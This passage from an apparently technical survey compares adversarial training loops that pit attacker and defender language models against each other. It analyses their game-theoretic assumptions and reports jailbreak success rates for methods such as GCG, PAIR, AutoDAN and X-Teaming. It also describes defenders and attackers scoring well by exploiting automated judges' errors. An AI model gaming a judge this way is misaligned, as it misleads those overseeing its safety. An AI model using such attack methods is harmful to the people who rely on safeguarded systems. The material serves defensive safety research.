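Ma and colleagues state that GRTS converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their proof borrows from fictitious play, a method in which each player repeatedly responds to the opponent's average past play. Leaving out some indices, the proposition assumes that each player's strategy π changes by the rule

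new π = (1 − α) π + α (best response + noise),

where α is a step size that shrinks over time. It also assumes that the diversity bonus is concave and that its weight τ goes to zero.

GRTS as described does not follow this rule. It solves the payoff table from scratch in each iteration, so a model's probability can drop from 0.9 to 0 in one step, whereas fictitious play with small steps would lower it gradually. The proof also requires the best responses to become exact as τ shrinks. PPO may not meet this requirement, because there is no known limit on its error.

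The concavity condition is also a problem, because distance is not concave. A concave function never falls below the straight line between two points on its graph. But when a new attacker's features move in a straight line through those of a stored attacker, the distance between the two falls to zero and then rises again.

Even the condition on the step size is too weak. The proposition asks only that α shrink faster than 1/log *t*, where *t* counts the steps. Steps of 1/*t*², starting at *t* = 2, meet this condition. But the starting strategy then keeps a weight of

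(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2

forever, however bad it is. To rule this out, the step sizes must also add up to infinity.

The proposition therefore doesn't explain the fall in exploitability. Dinh and colleagues' result for approximate oracles fits GRTS better because it concerns the double oracle algorithm itself, but it requires a known limit on the oracles' errors.

### Training both sides directly

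Self-RedTeam, a system by Liu and colleagues, uses one language model for both roles. The model receives a harmful or harmless seed request, rewrites it as the attacker, and then answers the rewritten version as the defender. It can reason privately in each role before it writes. A judge scores the exchange, and reinforcement learning updates the shared parameters with opposite rewards for the two roles. Liu and colleagues found that this worked only when they normalized the rewards separately for each role. The system keeps no earlier models or attacks.

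Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse, based on similarity in meaning, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the seed requests were about something else. Across five models and 14 safety benchmarks, Self-RedTeam lowered attack success rates by up to 95% on models that had already gone through safety training.

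However, a Nash equilibrium is defined by changes to one player's strategy at a time, and when both players share the same parameters θ, every update changes both strategies. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) also argues that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is necessarily unsafe as a defender. The paper's system, AdvGame, therefore trains two separate models.

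So does MAGIC. Wen and colleagues first fine-tune the attacker on examples of 20 ways to reword a request, because an ordinary safety-trained model mostly refuses to write attacks. They then train the two models in turns, keeping one frozen while the other learns. The learning method, group relative policy optimization, generates several outputs for the same input and gives each one the score

(reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

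If every attack in a group fails in the same way, all the rewards are equal, and this score gives the attacker no information about which attack came closest. A strong defender can therefore stall the attack search. MAGIC also trains each model only against the other's latest version, so nothing in the method prevents the cycles that attack-and-patch training can fall into.

AdvGame updates both models at every step. The only record it keeps of earlier versions is a running average of each model's parameters. Paulus and colleagues use these averaged models to generate the training examples and find that this makes training more stable. As in the two-prompt example, each average is a single model and doesn't behave like a mixture of the earlier ones. Paulus and colleagues applied AdvGame to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They report that the resulting defenders resist strong adaptive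 attacks better than earlier defended models and remain as useful as before.

### Why AdvGame is not zero-sum

Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. In AdvGame, the defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by giving safe information on a related subject. Suppose a good answer earns the defender 1 and any other answer earns 0. For a harmful request, the possible rewards are as follows.

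| Answer | Defender | Attacker, if zero-sum | Attacker in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum version, the attacker is rewarded as much when the defender produces gibberish as when it gives harmful help. If confusing the defender is easier, the attacker learns to do that, and the defender gets little practice against real attacks. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests or deflects harmless ones. The attacker then has to make the defender mistake one type of request for the other.

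A developer could keep the game zero-sum by not penalizing the defender for answering a harmful request with gibberish. But gibberish in reply to a harmless request is a real failure, so the developer has to penalize the defender for it, and in a zero-sum game the attacker gains the same amount.

A game that isn't zero-sum can have several equilibria with different losses for the defender, so it has no single game value. Strategies from different equilibria may also work badly together. For example, two drivers heading towards each other are at an equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but they will collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

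The two bounds also no longer work as a stopping rule, because the upper bound requires an attacker that maximizes the defender's loss, and AdvGame's attacker may not. Suppose one prompt gets harmful help 30% of the time, and another gets gibberish 90% of the time. AdvGame's attacker prefers the first prompt, which suggests a worst case of 0.3. If the developer counts gibberish as a full failure, the worst case is at least 0.9. The developer could search separately for the prompt with the highest loss and compute both bounds for that loss, but the bounds need not meet when AdvGame reaches its equilibrium.

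Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium under certain assumptions. They assume that the defender can choose its answer to each prompt independently, which a network with shared parameters can't do exactly. They also assume that the defender's best answer doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. This second assumption seems to fail when the attacker can turn a harmful seed and a harmless seed into the same text. The defender sees only the text, so its best answer depends on how often the attacker produces that text from each seed.

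### A worst case among natural prompts

AdvGame also penalizes the attacker for departing from natural text. The attacker maximizes its expected reward minus

β ln(ρ(*a*) / ρ₀(*a*)),

where ρ(*a*) is the probability that it writes prompt *a*, ρ₀(*a*) is the probability that an unmodified language model would write it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without such a penalty, the search can drift into unreadable strings.

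An attacker who always sends the same prompt incurs a penalty of β ln(1/ρ₀(*a*)). If β is 0.01 and the ordinary model would write the prompt with probability 10⁻²⁰, the penalty is about 0.46. For a random-looking string with probability 10⁻⁹⁴, it is about 2.16. If the highest possible reward is 1, the second prompt is never worth sending, even if it makes the model fail every time.

If the reward is the loss *u*(*a*, θ), the best total the attacker can reach is

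β ln Σ ρ₀(*a*) e^(*u*(*a*, θ)/β).

This number lies between the average loss on ordinary prompts and the true worst case. It approaches the worst case as β goes to zero, provided the ordinary model gives every prompt some probability. If the only harmful prompt has a loss of 1, the result is 0.54 when that prompt's probability is 10⁻²⁰ and practically 0 when it is 10⁻⁹⁴. The penalized search therefore combines how harmful a prompt is with how likely someone is to write it. That can be useful for estimating everyday risk, but an attacker who runs a program like GCG doesn't care whether the prompt looks natural.

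Paulus and colleagues accept this limit and suggest stopping other attacks with a filter that rejects improbable text. Such a filter would also make the worst case well defined again, as the highest loss among prompts that pass the filter. The attacker's search would then need a fixed cutoff that matches the filter instead of a gradual penalty.

### Keeping old attacks

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, use a similar penalty but keep every successful prompt. An attacker with 1.5 billion parameters searches for prompts that lead to replies a classifier rates as harmful. At regular intervals, the program fine-tunes the defender to refuse all the prompts found so far. It then resets the attacker, so the next search has to look for weaknesses that remain. The developer trains the final defender on the whole collection of prompts.

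This is close to the method that re-solves the whole defence each round, but fine-tuning lowers the average loss on the collected prompts rather than the largest loss.

Yun and colleagues compared Active Attacks, the adaptive version, with the same attacker trained against a fixed defender. The adaptive version's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender trained on the fixed version's prompts. The fixed version's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a defender trained on the adaptive version's prompts. The adaptive version added about 6% to the training time. Across four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, defenders trained with Active Attacks resisted 99.71% of attacks from a range of red-teaming methods, compared with 91.00% for defenders trained on the fixed version's prompts and 39.59% for models without any extra training.

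### Measuring collapse and forgetting

DACE, a successor to MAGIC, keeps old attacks and also measures what happens without them. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, sort attacks into a grid of 12 types of harm and 10 styles of wording, which gives 120 cells. They measure an attacker's variety by the entropy of its attacks over the cells,

*H* = −Σ *s* ln *s*,

where *s* is the share of attacks in a cell. The entropy is 0 if all attacks fall in one cell and ln 120, or about 4.79, if they are spread evenly. In their definition, the attacker has collapsed when *H*/ln 120 falls below a chosen threshold.

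For forgetting, they take the attacks that succeeded at an earlier training step *t*₀ and calculate

*F*(*t*₀, *t*) = average of (success rate at step *t* − success rate at step *t*₀).

The defender counts as having forgotten if *F* exceeds a chosen tolerance. This definition misses an important case. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time at step 100, 5% at step 200 after retraining, and 80% again at step 300. The defender has lost everything it learned about that attack, but *F*(100, 300) is 0. The paper's measurements avoid this problem by replaying old attacks against the final defender.

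To prevent collapse, DACE rewards the attacker for using neglected cells. The reward is the increase in entropy from adding an attack to the archive, divided by the largest increase that any cell would give. An attack in the emptiest cell therefore gets the full reward of 1. Failed attacks get half as much as successful ones. To prevent forgetting, DACE adds 32 attacks from the archive to every batch of 64 new attacks for the defender.

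| | Cells used | Entropy | Success of attacks from step 100 | Success of attacks from step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 4.32 | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| No diversity reward | 34.7% | 2.49 | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| No replayed attacks | 99.1% | 4.25 | 24.5% | 12.8% |

The first two columns describe the archive at step 300, and the last two show how often old attacks still worked against the final defender. Without the diversity reward, the entropy of 2.49 corresponds to an even spread over about 12 cells, compared with 75 for the full system. Without replay, the attacks stay varied, but those from step 100 work about twice as often as those from step 300, as expected if the defender forgets earlier attacks. There was only one run of each version, but the differences are large.

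The comparison with MAGIC is less clear. In the last 15 steps of training, DACE's attacks used 88% of the cells and MAGIC's used 46%, but the entropies were almost the same, at 3.46 and 3.38. By Yu and colleagues' own definition of collapse, the two attackers hardly differ, because many of DACE's additional cells contain few attacks. They differed much more when tested on four models that neither had trained against. Averaged over those models, MAGIC's attacker succeeded 44% of the time at step 150 and 14% at step 300, compared with 33% for the untrained attacker. DACE's attacker improved from 63% to 68%.

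### How the archive differs from an attacker's mixture

DACE's archive plays a role like that of the list *A*′ in the double oracle algorithm, but its weights come from estimates of danger, not from a restricted game. For each attack, the archive counts *s* replays in which it worked and *f* in which it failed, and estimates its threat as

(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*).

The program shrinks both counts by 10% each round because older results are less informative about the current defender. It then draws a random threat level for each attack, from a wider distribution if it has tested the attack less, and replays the attacks with the highest levels.

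A new attack starts with *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, for an estimate of 2/3. After two failed replays, the estimate falls to 2/5, which is below the cutoff of 0.45, so the program deletes the attack. Each replay samples four answers and counts as a failure if all four are safe. An attack that works 5% of the time therefore fails two replays in a row with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A real attacker who sent that prompt 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

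Deleting weak attacks saves computation, but it breaks the first half of the proof for finite games, which relies on lists that only grow. If the defender later becomes vulnerable to a deleted prompt, the attacker has to find it again.

### Tests against unseen attackers

The developer needs to know how well the defender handles attacks that the loop did not produce. Yu and colleagues report such tests for three of the systems, all on the same 7-billion-parameter model. They took the figures for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC from Wen and colleagues and ran the same protocol on DACE. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

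| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25.6 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 12.2 |
| GCG, an optimized string | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| PAIR, repeated rewriting | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 | 17.8 |
| TAP, branching rewriting | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 | 33.4 |
| AutoDAN, evolved prompts | 47.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 | 22.2 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, a library of strategies | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 | 42.8 |
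| X-Teaming, several messages | 94.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 79.1 |

All three systems help, and DACE helps most. But the strongest single-message attack still succeeds 43% of the time against DACE's defender. X-Teaming, which tries ten strategies for each request and needs only one to work, succeeds 79% of the time. The worst-case success rate remains high for all three systems, even counting only attacks that researchers had already published.

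On a separate set of 600 harmful requests, DACE's final attacker succeeded against its own defender only 5.3% of the time. The same language model without any attack training succeeded 10.3% of the time. Yu and colleagues interpret the attacker's low success rate as evidence of a strong defence, and its success against other models supports them. But the attacker isn't playing a best response in the game, because it could almost double its success rate by going back to its untrained version. However, the test gave the attacker a different prompt template from the one it had trained with.

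Yu and colleagues also tested DACE's attacker outside the training loop, using it as the prompt-writing model in AutoDAN-Turbo to attack two commercial models. It succeeded in 15.0% of attacks against Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.9% against GPT-5.5, compared with 6.9% and 10.0% for the untrained version. Training against a small defender can therefore produce attacks that work on much larger models, whether or not the loop has reached an equilibrium.

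### Errors of the automated judge

In all these systems, an automated judge supplies the payoffs, and training can exploit its mistakes. DACE uses Qwen3Guard as its judge during training. Yu and colleagues scored the same defenders with two other judges on 2,000 adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset.

| Judge | Original model | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
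| WildGuard | 86.3% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 26.2% | 25.7% |

The count of harmful answers from DACE's defender is almost four times as high under either of the other two judges as under the judge it trained with. By GPT-4o's count, DACE's lead over MAGIC shrinks from 13 percentage points to half a point, or about ten prompts. But DACE kept its lead in 22 of 24 such comparisons across several benchmarks, so the ranking is more reliable than the measured rates of harmful answers.

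Training seems to make the judges disagree more. On 320 plain harmful requests, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o gave the original model nearly the same failure rate, 25.0% and 25.6%. For DACE's defender, they gave 0.9% and 12.2%. Yu and colleagues attribute this gap to GPT-4o's finer scale, which can separate answers that a simpler judge rates as equally safe. The gap could also arise if the defender had learned to write answers that Qwen3Guard wrongly accepts. When Yu and colleagues trained a defender with WildGuard and scored it with Qwen3Guard, its failure rate was 7.4%, so the gains don't depend on a single judge, though the two safety classifiers may make some of the same mistakes.

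A judge may miss only 1% of harmful answers in an ordinary test, but the defender's training favours answers with good scores, so the missed answers can become common in the final model. The judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its error in the game. The true worst case is at most the worst case the judge measures plus the judge's largest error on any prompt, and nobody has a bound on that error.

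Judges can also score harmless text as harmful. Ma and colleagues found that their toxicity model gave high harm scores to ordinary news headlines about Donald Trump, while another widely used detector did not flag them. They also trained one toxicity model on 30,000 examples and another on 300,000. The smaller dataset led to overfitting, much less stable training and more repetitive attackers.

Liu, Kemik and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia found the same problem in a training loop close to production use. Their paper, *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), describes training an attacker against the safety filters of a financial services system. Each of the 50 rounds uses four attack goals, with 12 attempts at each. In early tests, manual checks showed that the automated score could overstate the number of real breaches.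 Some apparent successes occurred because a filter was temporarily unavailable, and others were correct refusals that the judge had misclassified.

Two errors were specific to the attacker's goals. In one task, the attacker had to hide a particular piece of personal data from a detector, but it could appear to win by leaving the data out. In other tasks, the judge credited the attacker with breaking one policy when the reply had broken a different one or none. Liu, Kemik and colleagues now check that the required data is present, and they count an empty reply or an unreadable judgement as a failed attack.

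Any loss a search finds is a lower bound on the worst case unless false successes inflate it. False successes also make the defender train against weaknesses it doesn't have. A developer can correct them by having people review the results rated most harmful. Missed harm is harder to correct, since reviewers would have to look through the answers that the judge labeled safe.

AdvGame uses a judge that picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, since language models compare more reliably than they score. But these comparisons don't give losses, because in AdvGame's model the probability that the judge prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. The defender's judge always compares answers to the same prompt, so its preferences can't show whether one prompt is more harmful than another, which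 a developer has to know to identify the worst one.

### What each system leaves out

The last column of this table concerns attacks on the defender by methods that were not part of its training.

| System | Kept from earlier rounds | Restricted game solved | Gap measured | Test against unseen attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRTS | All attackers and defenders | Yes | Yes, from 6.2 to about 0.8 | Only an attacker trained on a fixed defender |
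| Self-RedTeam | Nothing | No | No | Yes, up to 89.9% success |
| AdvGame | Running average of parameters | No | No | Yes, adaptive attacks |
| MAGIC | Nothing | No | No | Yes, up to 85.4% success |
| Active Attacks | All successful prompts | No | No | Yes, 0.3% success on average |
| DACE | Up to 4,000 prompts | No | No | Yes, up to 79.1% success |

The percentages are not comparable across all rows, because Active Attacks used different models, attackers and judges.

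GRTS is the only system that measures a gap, but it has the narrowest test against outside attackers. Combining a gap measurement with broader tests would not be difficult. Yu and colleagues already tested DACE's attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other, and the resulting table of success rates is a restricted game that they didn't solve.

Later attackers did better against every defender, and later defenders did better against every attacker, so the table's solution is for each player to use their latest model rather than a mixture. When the attacker and defender came from the same round, attacks succeeded between 1.6% and 3.4% of the time, so the restricted value is at most 3.4%. To turn the table into a useful estimate of the gap, a developer would have to add outside attackers such as AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming as new rows, score everything with the same judge,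 and train the next defender against the new solution.
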